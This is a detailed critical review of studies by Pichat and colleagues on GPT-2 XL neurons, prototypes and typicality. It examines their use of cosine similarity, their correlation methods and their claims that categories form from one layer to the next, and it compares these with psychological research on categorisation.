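Even as a general measure of likeness, the cosine can be arbitrary in some simple models that learn vectors for prediction, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* Suppose a model predicts whether a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector, and two films have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Their cosine is 0. Tripling the first number in every film vector and dividing the first number in every user vector by three leaves all the dot products, and so all the predictions, unchanged. But the two films are now at $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. For some of these models, training favours neither version.

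GPT-2 XL isn't a linear model of this kind, and its layer normalisation ties the scales of the dimensions together, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it. Steck and colleagues argue that deep models have a related problem because their training combines several methods of keeping the numbers small, each with unintended effects on the cosines.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from measuring angles between vectors that were trained for something else. If training keeps every vector at length 1, the vectors can't be rescaled, and cosine gives the same ordering as ordinary distance. That defence doesn't help with GPT-2 XL's embeddings, which have no such constraint. It may help more with the other three models, which were designed to compare texts, but those texts are phrases and sentences, not fragments such as "isky". Pichat and colleagues trust GPT-2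 XL's cosines most because they vary more from pair to pair, but a wider spread doesn't make a measure more accurate. The convergence result is more convincing because it appears in all four sets of embeddings.

A large component shared by every token's vector also raises the cosines between unrelated tokens. If the shared component accounts for a third of each vector's squared length, for example, unrelated tokens have an average cosine of about 0.33. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that a training penalty designed to lower the average cosine did so by changing the mean of the embeddings, without making them spread more evenly in all directions. An average of 0.38 could therefore come largely from what all tokens share. Testing this would require comparing it with the average for random tokens, or subtracting the mean vector before computing the cosines.

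Word frequency and spelling also affect the cosine. In a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (2022) found that the cosine was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of a word's frequency, and about 0.06 higher when both uses had the same word form. These figures are for words in context, so they don't transfer directly to GPT-2 XL's fixed embeddings. But the rise that the group attributes to meaning is only 0.05 to 0.07, and its lists of core tokens include many rare fragments and many repeated words that differ only in a capital letter or a space. If such near-duplicates are more common at the top of the ranking, they could produce part of the rise. One could check this by keeping one form of each word and comparing the remaining tokens with random ones of the same frequency.

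## Prototypes and typical members

The tokens at the top of a neuron's ranking are slightly more alike than those lower down, and Pichat and colleagues conclude that these top tokens are the neuron's prototypes in Rosch's sense, or close to them. They add that the true prototype is an imaginary token whose vector would make the neuron's weighted sum as large as possible.

"Prototype" here can mean three things: the average of a category's members, the member that people judge most typical, or the item that scores highest on a formula. In everyday categories, the average and the most typical member tend to be close together, as Rosch and Mervis found using family resemblance scores, but the highest-scoring item may not be near either.

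### Averages and extremes

Suppose five fruits each have a score for sweetness and a score for juiciness, and a neuron with weights (1, 1) adds the two scores.

| Fruit | Sweetness, juiciness | Distance from the average | Weighted sum | Cosine with weights (1, 1) | Cosine with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3, 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Orange | 3, 4 | 1.7 | 7 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
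| Banana | 3, 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1, 3 | 2.7 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Date | 8, 1 | 4.6 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The average of the five is (3.6, 2.4), which would score 6, and the apple is nearest to it. The date is furthest from the average but scores highest, because its sweetness more than makes up for its dryness. A date twice as sweet and juicy would score 18. With raw numbers, scores have no upper limit, so the imaginary token with the highest possible sum doesn't exist.

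Layer normalisation solves that problem in GPT-2 XL, because with inputs of equal length only the cosine with the weights matters. By cosine, the apple comes first and the date last. (Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean. The example leaves this out, because two numbers would then show only which of them was larger.)

But equal lengths don't guarantee that the average scores highest. With the weights (1, 0), which count only sweetness, the date comes first again. Fixing the length removes the advantage of large numbers, but lopsided ones can still have an advantage. The top token will lie near the average only if the weights point roughly towards the average.

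In GPT-2 XL, the imaginary prototype is the input of length 40 that points in the same direction as the neuron's adjusted weights after their mean is subtracted. Real tokens may be far from it. For instance, if the strongest tokens had a cosine of 0.3 with the weights, they would be at an angle of about 73 degrees to the prototype. One could measure the angle between a neuron's weights and the average of its core tokens' input vectors, but the study doesn't do this.

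The group's view still has some merit. If a neuron's tokens are otherwise unrelated, the geometry of the weighted sum implies that a strongly activating token resembles the other members more, on average, than a weakly activating one does, so it would also have a high family resemblance. Rosch and Mervis also held that the most prototypical members of a category are those least like the members of other categories. Similarly, a neuron whose weights separate some tokens from the rest will give high scores to tokens that are unlike the rest.

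However, Rosch and Mervis expected resemblance within a category and difference from other categories to go together in natural categories of concrete objects, whose attributes occur in regular combinations. The drinks, sweets and European places that activate neuron 113 don't form such a category. "Finland" activates the neuron more strongly than "whiskey", so it would be closer to the prototype, but it's hard to see what makes Finland the better member.

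Rosch and Mervis's account of typicality could have been disproved by experiment, because they collected typicality ratings separately from lists of attributes. For the tokens that activate a neuron, the only measure is the activation, which already serves as the degree of membership. If it also serves as the measure of typicality, the most activating tokens are the most typical by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

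### Ideals

In psychology, the idea that extremes matter to typicality comes from Barsalou rather than Rosch. He called the properties that best serve a category's purpose its ideals. In *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985), he compared three possible sources of typicality: closeness to an ideal, similarity to the average member, and how often people think they have met the item as a member of the category. Ideals and frequency predicted typicality in both common and goal-based categories, while similarity to the average did so only in common ones.

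Barsalou notes that ideals can matter even when few or no members have them. The group's imaginary token is in the same position. Later research found that ideals play a central role well beyond goal-based categories. For example, Elizabeth Lynch and colleagues reported in 2000 that tree experts use ideals rather than averages to rate how good an example a tree is.

The group's claim would therefore be more convincing as a claim about ideals, the members that serve a category's goal well. Pichat and colleagues come close to making this claim when, in the same discussion, they call neurons' categories ad hoc on the grounds that they exist to help predict the next token. But a high activation doesn't show that a token serves that goal well, because how much a neuron helps prediction depends on its outgoing weights and on what the rest of the model is doing.

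The group's ranking ignores Barsalou's other factor, frequency. It orders tokens by average activation, so a rare word fragment can be a neuron's prototype, whereas people rarely choose an animal they have hardly ever come across as their best example of a bird.

### Human ratings and model vectors

Typicality ratings from people provide the independent measure that the group lacks. Several researchers have compared such ratings with language models' whole vectors or answers, rather than with single neurons. In 2021, Kanishka Misra, Allyson Ettinger and Julia Rayz tested whether models assign a higher probability to a statement that an item belongs to a category when the item is typical, and whether typicality affects how readily models extend new information about an item to its category. They found only modest agreement with people.

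In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison. They combined ratings from Rosch's 1973 and 1975 studies with those from the 1978 study in which students disagreed about bookends, which gave them 1,049 items in 34 categories. They tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Most were decoders, which predict the next token from the earlier ones, as GPT-2 does. Others were encoders such as BERT, which process text in both directions and are used more to represent text than to write it. The team also included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

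From each model they took static embeddings, the kind that Pichat's group uses, and vectors from every later layer after the model had processed the item in a short sentence, such as "This is a robin." They first tested whether the vectors reflected the human categories. They used the k-means algorithm to sort the items into as many groups as there were categories, based only on the distances between vectors. They scored the result by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when the groups match the human categories exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

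The score at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, but this is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where no static score is above 0.29 and the largest Llama 3.1 model scores below 0.04 on all three sets of ratings. The finding that models recover broad categories is therefore better supported for the later layers than for the embeddings.

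They then computed the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated these cosines with the human typicality ratings. The table gives some of the rank correlations. "Best layer" means the layer that best recovered the categories.

| Model | Vectors | 1973 ratings | 1975 ratings | 1978 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | Fixed | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
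| BERT-large | Static | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large | Best layer | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Static | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Static | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Best layer | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| GPT-2 Small | Best layer | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Most decoders' static embeddings had correlations with typicality below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best usually tracked typicality even less well, though GPT-2 Medium is a partial exception. Shani and colleagues infer that models represent broad categories and fine distinctions at different depths. They may be right, but they chose each model's layer by how well it separated categories, so another layer may track typicality better than either the chosen layer or the static embeddings.

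Their method may also have lowered the correlations. With 552 items, as in the 1975 ratings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.084 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the correlations they mark as significant begin at just that value. They therefore appear to have correlated all the items at once, and not category by category. A small example shows why this matters:

| Item | Human rating | Cosine with category name |
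|---|---|---|
| Bird 1 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Bird 2 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Bird 3 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Furniture 1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Furniture 2 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Furniture 3 | 2 | 0.56 |

Within each category, ranking the items by cosine gives the same order as the human ratings, so the rank correlation is 1. Across all six items it is only 0.2, because the furniture words all happen to be closer to "furniture" than the bird words are to "bird".

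It also isn't entirely clear what they compared the items with. The main text describes a comparison with the category's name, but the captions to the full results describe one with the average of its members. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, list this choice among several that can materially change such a result, along with the choice of layer and how a model splits words into tokens. They warn that a strong fit between a model and people under one set of choices may vanish under another. The same must be true of a weak fit. GPT-2 splits the items into 2.3 tokens on average, so its static vector for a word is often an average of the vectors for fragments, while Word2Vec has a vector for the whole word. But Shani and colleagues checked for an effect of token counts and found none.

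### Compression and meaning

Shani and colleagues explain the weak correlations by a difference in what people and models optimise. Any system of categories has to balance economy against detail, and they measure the balance with a single quantity, which is lower when the balance is better:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 if they form a single group, 1 if they form two groups of four, and 3 if every item is on its own. The second term is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the average vector of its group, $\bar{e}_c$. It is largest with a single group and zero when every item is on its own. The constant $\beta$, set to 1, determines the weight of the second term.

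The k-means groups in the models' vectors had lower values of $\mathcal{L}$ than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress heavily and lose nuance, while people keep categories that are statistically inefficient but useful for flexible reasoning.

This comparison favours the models from the start. The formula requires a vector for every item, and people don't supply any, so the spread of a human category has to be calculated from a model's vectors. K-means forms its groups by minimising this same spread, so human categories could hardly score better with the same number of groups, whatever people's minds were like. The result is evidence that human categories differ from the tightest clusters in a model's vectors, which the first test had already shown, but it is much weaker evidence about what people or models optimise. Better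 compression was also not significantly associated with better performance. Across 13 models, the correlation between $\mathcal{L}$ and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.20.

### Follow-ups in 2026

If typicality is hard to detect in whole vectors, it might still show up in the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, mainly on a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. They represented each word by the set of features it activates and measured the similarity of two words as the number of features they share divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If "robin" activates five features and "bird" activates four, and they share three, their similarity is 3/6, or 0.5.

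Bolik and colleagues calculated the correlation with human typicality separately for each category, so pooling can't explain their result. In most categories the correlation was around zero. The features were also no better than the original vectors at recovering category boundaries. The researchers confirmed that ordinary vectors track typicality poorly. But their measure records only whether a feature is active, so if "robin" activates a bird feature at 3 and "penguin" activates it at 1, the two count the same. The measure therefore ignores activation strength, which matters most for the group's analogy.

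*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes a method closer to prototype theory, for ten moral categories. The prototype of each category is the average vector of the actions with the highest membership ratings, after subtracting the overall mean. The method correlates actions' closeness to the prototype with their rated typicality at each layer, and the main reported result is the correlation at the best layer. This could locate typicality more precisely than Shani and colleagues did, but the way the prototype is built and the choice of the best layer both raise the correlation. Actions included in an average are close to it by construction, and the highest correlation among many layers will be high partly by chance. A stricter test would use some actions to choose the layer and others to compute the correlation.

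Typical members stand out much more clearly in models' answers than in their vectors. For *The One-Word Census* (2026), researchers asked 105 models to name members of various categories. For trees, 95 per cent of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31 per cent of people's first answers. Fourteen per cent of people named an orange as their first fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers did. Naming a member first isn't the same as rating it typical, and the models and people didn't do a matched experiment. Still, the models plainly favour some members over others, and more uniformly than people do.

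*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares models' and people's ratings of how common a feature is within a category and of its cue validity, which is how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. Depending on the model, the correlation with people's ratings was between 0.38 and 0.85 for how common the features were, and between 0.34 and 0.77 for cue validity. Many models can therefore produce graded judgements about categories when asked, so the information must be available somewhere inside them, even if it is largely not reflected in the cosine between two words.

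### What follows for single neurons

None of these researchers compared a single neuron's activation with typicality ratings, so their results neither confirm nor refute the claim about prototypes. A neuron can give most of its weight to the few directions that matter, so its activation could track how typical a bird is even where the cosine similarity between whole vectors doesn't.

However, the results weaken Pichat and colleagues' evidence that the top tokens are prototypes. They inferred this from the rise in the cosines between those tokens, which was steepest in GPT-2 XL's own embeddings. In GPT-2 Medium, a smaller model of the same family, the cosine between static embeddings hardly tracks human judgements of typicality. If the same is true of GPT-2 XL, a slightly higher cosine among the top tokens gives little reason to think that people would find them typical of any category.

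A direct test would be fairly easy. One could put the names of several dozen birds with known typicality ratings into the same sentence, one at a time, record the activations of a layer's 6,400 neurons, and pick out the neurons whose activations follow the ratings for half the birds. These neurons would have to be checked on the other half, because about 320 neurons would pass a 5 per cent test on the first half by chance. The same recordings would show whether a neuron that passed responds most to the birds people find typical, to those nearest the average bird, or to an extreme such as the smallest.

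## How one layer's categories are said to form the next layer's

Much of what Pichat and colleagues say about prototypes and polysemantic neurons depends on their view that a neuron's category is built from parts of earlier neurons' categories. They developed this view in three papers posted between December 2024 and March 2025, which study the step from layer 0 to layer 1 of GPT-2 XL.

### Priming, attention and phasing

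In *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, Pichat and colleagues describe a neuron's weighted sum in terms of three processes. Priming corresponds to the inputs (the activations of precursor neurons), attention to the weights, and phasing to the addition. For each of the 6,400 neurons in layer 1, they took its 100 core tokens and the ten layer 0 neurons with the highest connection weights to it.

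In psychology, priming is when one stimulus makes it easier to respond to a later, related one. People recognise "nurse" as a word faster after reading "doctor", and a common explanation is that activation spreads in memory from one concept to its neighbours. Pichat and colleagues suppose that activation also spreads from a precursor to the neuron it feeds, so a token that strongly activates the precursors should rank high in the later neuron. They added up each core token's activations in the ten precursors and averaged these sums across neurons at each rank from 1 to 100. The rank correlation between a token's rank and the average sum was 0.94.

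Pichat and colleagues treat connection weights, which set how much a neuron takes up from each precursor, as the counterpart to selective attention. For each of a neuron's core tokens, they added up the connection weights of the precursors that share it. They call these shared tokens taken-tokens. Averaged across neurons, these sums had a rank correlation of 0.999 with activation.

Phasing is the group's own term for several precursors responding to the same token, so that their contributions add up. In the group's example, one precursor has weapons as core tokens, such as "gun", "sword" and "grenade", and another has kitchen utensils, such as "spatula" and "colander". Both also have "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver", and the later neuron picks out these three. To test the idea, the researchers counted, for each token, how many of the ten precursors have it as a core token. The correlation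 between this count and activation averaged 0.976 across neurons and was positive in 99 per cent of them.

The table shows how the three measures would work in this example if the weapons neuron had a connection weight of 0.6 and the kitchen neuron 0.5. The activations are invented, and a dash means the token isn't a core token and contributes nothing.

| Token | Weapons neuron | Kitchen neuron | Sum of activations (priming) | Sum of weights (attention) | Number of precursors (phasing) | Weighted sum |
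|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grenade" | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.40 |
| "knife" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.95 |
| "cleaver" | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.60 |
| "sword" | 2.5 | – | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.50 |
| "mortar" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.40 |
| "colander" | – | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

"Grenade" ranks first although only one precursor responds to it, and "sword" ranks above "mortar". The neuron adds up its inputs from the precursors, so being in both lists helps a token but isn't necessary for a high rank. The neuron would pick out exactly the three shared tokens only if no token activated a single precursor very strongly.

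The attention measure is also almost the same as the phasing measure. A neuron's weights are the same for every token, so they can't by themselves explain why one token activates it more than another. The sums of weights differ between tokens because the tokens are in different numbers of precursors' lists. If all ten weights were equal, each sum would be the count multiplied by a constant. The correlations of 0.999 and 0.976 are therefore almost one result reported twice.

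Pichat and colleagues partly acknowledge this overlap. They ran a regression on all three factors together and obtained standardised coefficients of 0.86 for phasing, 0.56 for attention and 0.65 for priming, with $r^2$ values of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.54. They suspect that the factors are highly correlated, report outliers and non-normal errors, and call the results illustrative only. If each $r^2$ is the square of that factor's correlation with the outcome, these figures can't all come from one ordinary regression. Multiplying each coefficient by its factor's correlation and adding the products should give the share of variation that the factors explain together, but the total is about 1.7, and a share can't exceed 1.

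### What the correlations can show

The figures for priming and attention relate averages over thousands of neurons. Averaging removes most of the variation between neurons, so a faint tendency in each can become an almost perfect correlation. Suppose that two quantities have a correlation of $r$ in every neuron, and that everything else affecting them varies independently from neuron to neuron. Averaging over $N$ neurons divides the variance of this noise by $N$, and the correlation between the averages is

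$$R = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/N}}$$

If noise were independent across 6,400 neurons, a correlation of 0.035 in each would be enough to produce 0.94, and 0.27 would be enough for 0.999. Real neurons share many tokens, so their noise isn't independent and the true correlations are probably higher, but we can't tell how much higher from the headline figures. The paper also plots one example neuron for each factor, and describes the trend in the priming and attention examples as less pronounced.

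The average correlation of 0.976 for phasing is supposed to come from separate neurons, but it is too high to have been calculated from individual tokens. Many tokens are in the same number of precursors' lists, and these ties limit a rank correlation. If 60 of a neuron's tokens were in one precursor's list, 25 in two and 15 in three, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.87 even if activation always rose with the count. The researchers probably averaged the activations of tokens with the same count before correlating them with it.

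It is unclear whether any result could have counted against the hypotheses. Pichat and colleagues chose the ten precursors with the largest weights, and when a weight is positive, a larger input raises the sum by arithmetic. They say they expect the effects because of how the sum is built. A correlation near zero was still possible, because the ten precursors are a small part of the sum and the other inputs could have masked their effect. That result would have shown that the ten contribute little, but not that activation fails to spread. Since the averages would reveal even a tiny contribution, a network with random weights might well have passed the same test.

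A hypothesis about phasing could be easier to refute if it predicted more than addition. The paper says precursors produce a "resonance", which suggests that two together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. A weighted sum can't do this, but the GELU function that follows it can. Suppose a neuron's bias is $-1$ and each of two precursors adds 0.8. The activation is about $-0.16$ with neither active, $-0.08$ with one and 0.44 with both, so the second precursor raises it about seven times as much as the first. This effect would make the curve steeper as more precursors respond. The group's curve flattens, but core tokens all activate the neuron fairly strongly, and GELU is nearly straight at high values, so they are the wrong tokens for testing resonance.

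Measuring phasing from averages has another problem. "Mortar" can mean a weapon or a kitchen bowl, so it might activate the weapons neuron only in war reports and the kitchen neuron only in recipes. It would then be a core token of both neurons, and the group would count it as an intersection even though the two were never active at the same time. Showing that precursors respond together requires comparing their activations on the same occurrence of a word.

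The finding that attention sharpens distinctions has a simpler explanation too, which is that a range tends to widen as it includes more values. Strongly connected precursors shared more tokens with the later neuron (a correlation of 0.989), and those tokens had a wider range of activations there (0.988). Pichat and colleagues compare this to the stretching of distances in the generalized context model. But two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 are about 0.33 apart on average, while the highest and lowest of ten are about 0.82 apart. The precursors with more shared tokens would therefore have wider ranges even if their weights had no effect on how well the neuron distinguishes tokens.

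### What reaches a neuron in layer 1

The connection weight describes one route into a neuron, and writing out the full sum shows what else arrives. Before the neurons of layer 1 do their calculation, the residual stream at a position is

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{e} + \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{A}^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{6400} a_k \mathbf{u}_k + \mathbf{d} + \mathbf{A}^1$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the token's embedding, $\mathbf{p}$ encodes its position, and $\mathbf{A}^0$ and $\mathbf{A}^1$ are what the attention heads of the two layers add. Neuron $k$ of layer 0 has activation $a_k$ and outgoing weights $\mathbf{u}_k$, and $\mathbf{d}$ is a constant. If $\bar{h}$, $\sigma$ and $g_j$ are the mean, standard deviation and gains in the layer normalisation, and $w_j$ are the neuron's incoming weights, its sum before GELU is

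$$z = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j g_j w_j (h_j - \bar{h}) + \text{constant}$$

The contribution of neuron $k$ to this sum is

$$\frac{a_k}{\sigma}\Big(c_k - \bar{u}_k \sum_j g_j w_j\Big), \qquad c_k = \sum_j u_{kj}\, g_j\, w_j$$

where $\bar{u}_k$ is the mean of its outgoing weights. The quantity $c_k$ is the connection weight from OpenAI's lists. Besides the division by $\sigma$, it leaves out the correction for the mean, and the group's tests leave out much more:

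| What reaches the neuron | Whether the tests include it |
|---|---|
| The ten strongest precursors in layer 0 | Yes, apart from the effects of normalisation |
| The other 6,390 neurons in layer 0 | No, although each has a connection weight |
| The token's own embedding and its position | No |
| What layer 0's attention heads bring from earlier words | No |
| What layer 1's attention heads bring, including the output of layer 0 neurons at earlier positions | No |

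The embedding matters most for interpreting shared tokens, because neurons in both layers receive it. Suppose one number in the embedding is high for weapons, and is 2 for "sword". An earlier neuron and a later neuron each give this number a weight of 1. The earlier neuron outputs 2. The later neuron also has a connection weight of 0.1 to the earlier one, so its sum is $2 + 0.1 \times 2 = 2.2$. The two neurons would rank weapon words in the same order and have the same core tokens, but disconnecting them would lower the later neuron's sum only from 2.2 to 2.0. The group would say that the later neuron had taken its category from the earlier one, even though more than 90 per cent of its response came directly from the embedding.

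The best evidence that one layer's categories form the next layer's is that precursors with higher connection weights share more tokens with the later neuron, since this compares stronger and weaker connections. But the embedding could also produce this pattern. If an earlier neuron's outgoing weights resemble its incoming ones, it adds to the residual stream roughly what it responds to. A later neuron strongly connected to it then has similar incoming weights, so it responds to the same embeddings. One could settle the question by subtracting a precursor's contribution from the residual stream and recalculating the later neuron's activation for each shared token.

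### Categorical clipping

In *The Process of Categorical Clipping*, Pichat and colleagues compare a later neuron with one precursor neuron at a time. They divide the precursor's core tokens into taken-tokens, which are also core tokens of the later neuron, and left-tokens, which aren't. In one pair of neurons, the taken-tokens include "insured", "deductible", "coverage", "reimburse" and "obamacare", which all relate to health insurance.

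The paper also draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who distinguished two ways of forming an abstract idea. A child can abstract a property from things she perceives, such as their colour, or from her own activity, such as putting things in order. Piaget called the second kind reflective abstraction. Pichat and colleagues see its stages in the network, because the network's own activity produces a neuron's category, and the next layer takes that category as input and combines it with others in a new sum. Any network with several layers fits this description, whether or not it has learned anything useful.

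Their first prediction is that a later neuron takes up tokens that are more alike than the precursor's core tokens in general. They tested this on the 9,007 neuron pairs, out of 64,000, that had at least six taken-tokens and six left-tokens.

| Embeddings | Taken-tokens | All core tokens | Left-tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.537 | 0.399 | 0.394 |
| Alibaba | 0.681 | 0.585 | 0.581 |
| BERT | 0.907 | 0.892 | 0.892 |

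With GPT-2 XL's embeddings, the taken-tokens had the higher average cosine similarity in 95 per cent of pairs. The difference of 0.14 is much larger than the rise of 0.05 to 0.07 between the bottom and top of a neuron's ranking. This is the clearest regularity in the papers on how categories form, and it can correspond to a meaning people recognise, as it does for the health insurance words.

Part of the rise comes from selecting tokens twice. Tokens that activate two neurons must align with both sets of weights, which makes them more alike even if neither neuron feeds the other. Suppose the two neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular, a token's input has a cosine of $c$ with the weights of each neuron that selects it, and the rest of the input has an average cosine of $r$ between tokens. The expected cosine is then $c^2 + (1-c^2)r$ between two core tokens of one neuron, and $2c^2 + (1-2c^2)r$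 between two tokens that both neurons select.

How much this explains depends on $r$, which nobody has measured for these tokens. With $c^2 = 0.19$ and $r = 0.26$, the cosine rises from 0.40 to 0.54, as in GPT-2 XL's embeddings. With $c^2 = 0.06$ and $r = 0.36$, it rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, and the geometry would explain less than a third of the difference. Comparing connected neurons with unconnected ones that share as many tokens would show whether the connection adds anything.

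Of the 64,000 pairs, 86 per cent shared fewer than six tokens, too few for this test. Pichat and colleagues interpret the low overlap as selectivity. Their significance test assumes that only 5 per cent of pairs should share so few, but they give no reason for that assumption. Two unrelated lists of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would share 0.2 tokens on average. By that standard, the 14 per cent of pairs that share six or more are more remarkable. The 86 per cent figure also limits the claim that a neuron builds its category from its precursors' categories, since most of the strongest precursors supply at most five of its 100 core tokens.

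The remaining tests look for a separation between taken- and left-tokens in the embedding space. One uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Pichat and colleagues added variables recording whether each token was taken or left, and gave these extra weight so that the analysis would produce an axis for the distinction, so the axis is partly a result of their method. They cite a guideline of ten cases per variable, which would require 16,000 tokens for the 1,600 embedding dimensions, but each analysis had only 100. They say the results call for caution.

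They then used t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional data onto a flat surface, keeping neighbours together where possible. In 87 per cent of 1,610 pairs, the centres of the taken- and left-tokens were in different quarters of the map. Two points placed at random would be in different quarters 75 per cent of the time. The centre of the whole map also lies between the centres of the two groups, so if the axes cross near it, the two groups' centres will tend to be in different quarters whatever their tokens mean.

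### Categorical restructuring

*Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* combines these ideas. Pichat and colleagues review psychologists' models of how categories are organised in memory, including networks of linked concepts, lists of features, and schemas that store the usual course of an event. They conclude that these models fit a neural network poorly, because the models describe a fixed structure, whereas each layer of a network forms new categories. The models also do not account for a category with several unrelated meanings, or for a neuron that takes only part of an earlier category. The researchers therefore rely on attention instead, which they consider a better guide to how one set of categories becomes another.

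The main example is neuron 121 in layer 1, whose category is labelled "unverified assertions". One of its precursors has mostly legal core tokens, and contributes "allegedly", "accusation" and "charges" but not "patent" or "arbitration". Two other precursors contribute overlapping sets of tokens, and "claim" and "allegedly" come from all three. In neuron 1, by contrast, the precursors contribute sets with little in common, such as "Juan" and "Puerto", "transfer" and "stint", and "goalkeeper" and "relegation".

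The group attributes the overlap in neuron 121 to phasing and the variety in neuron 1 to attention, which it says makes the token sets complement each other. Together the two concepts cover every case, because precursors that contribute the same tokens produce an intersection and those that contribute different tokens produce a union. No pattern of sharing could therefore contradict the theory unless the theory also predicted which neurons would form intersections and which would form unions. The variety in neuron 1 would also be expected under superposition, in which unrelated features share a neuron.

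OpenAI's GPT-4o, a later and more capable model than GPT-2 XL, sorted the tokens into clusters. Pichat and colleagues warn that these clusters are not intrinsic to the neurons. The paper labels neuron 1's category "cultural & social contexts", which is broad enough to include both footballers and job changes. The group didn't test whether such labels predict a neuron's activation on new text, as OpenAI had done with its descriptions.

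One of the three properties of restructuring that the paper tests is confluence, meaning that the sets of tokens a neuron takes from different precursors are partly alike. Across 9,463 comparisons, the average cosine similarity between these sets was 0.45, and 72 per cent of the comparisons were below 0.5. Pichat and colleagues treat the average as evidence of convergence and the 72 per cent as evidence that convergence is incomplete, so almost any value in the middle of the scale would have suited their hypothesis. The average is more informative when compared with the clipping study's figures, falling between the 0.40 for a precursor's core tokens in general and the 0.54 for tokens taken from a single precursor.

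Dispersion means that taken-tokens don't have similar activations. To test for it, the group took the average activation difference among the taken-tokens and subtracted the first quartile of the differences among all of the neuron's core tokens. The result was positive in 88 per cent of cases. But for values that follow a bell curve, the average difference is about two and a half times the first quartile, so a random selection of tokens would usually pass this test.

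Distancing means that the later neuron divides up tokens differently from its precursors. For a precursor's cluster $x$ and a later neuron's cluster $y$, Pichat and colleagues calculate

$$d = \text{mean}\cos(x, y) - \text{mean}\cos(x, x)$$

where the last term is the average cosine among the tokens within $x$. The average of $d$ over 138,367 comparisons was $-0.14$, and it was negative in 99.8 per cent of them. Yet GPT-4o had formed the clusters by putting related tokens together. If the words in a cluster of fruits have an average cosine of 0.6 with one another and 0.4 with a cluster of weapons, $d$ is $-0.2$, and this would be so even if both clusters came from the same neuron. To show that the categories change between layers, the group would have to find that clusters differ more between neurons than within one.

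### Priming and attention in people

Psychologists measure priming as a change in how people respond to one thing because of another. In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt asked people to judge whether two strings of letters were both words. Participants answered about 85 milliseconds faster when the words were associated, such as "bread" and "butter", than when they weren't. In the group's version, a single token activates one neuron and then another, without a second word. This is closer to the successive stages of recognising "butter" than to the effect of "bread" on recognising "butter".

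The human effect can also be absent or reversed, so finding it is a real discovery. In a study published in 1977, James Neely told people to expect parts of a building after the word "body". When the next word followed within about a quarter of a second, they still responded faster to "heart". After a longer delay, they responded faster to expected words such as "door" and more slowly to "heart". Neely could therefore separate an automatic association from a deliberate expectation, a distinction that has no counterpart in a weighted sum.

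Language models do have something closer to priming. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, so "doctor" can change how the model processes "nurse". In 2020 Misra, Ettinger and Rayz found that BERT assigned a word a higher probability after a related word than after an unrelated one, mainly when the rest of the sentence gave little indication of which word to expect. Pichat's group can't detect such effects in its data, because averaging a token's activations over contexts removes most of the influence of preceding words.

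The word "attention" fits a little better. Pichat and colleagues describe a theory in which people listening to one speaker weaken other voices without blocking them completely, and a small connection weight similarly lets a weak signal through. But people can also switch to another voice, and psychologists study such shifts by changing the instructions or cues while keeping the stimuli the same. In a common type of experiment that Michael Posner introduced, an arrow indicates where a light will probably appear, and people respond faster when the arrow is right and more slowly when it is wrong. A neuron's connection weights are the same for every text, so there is no such shift to observe.

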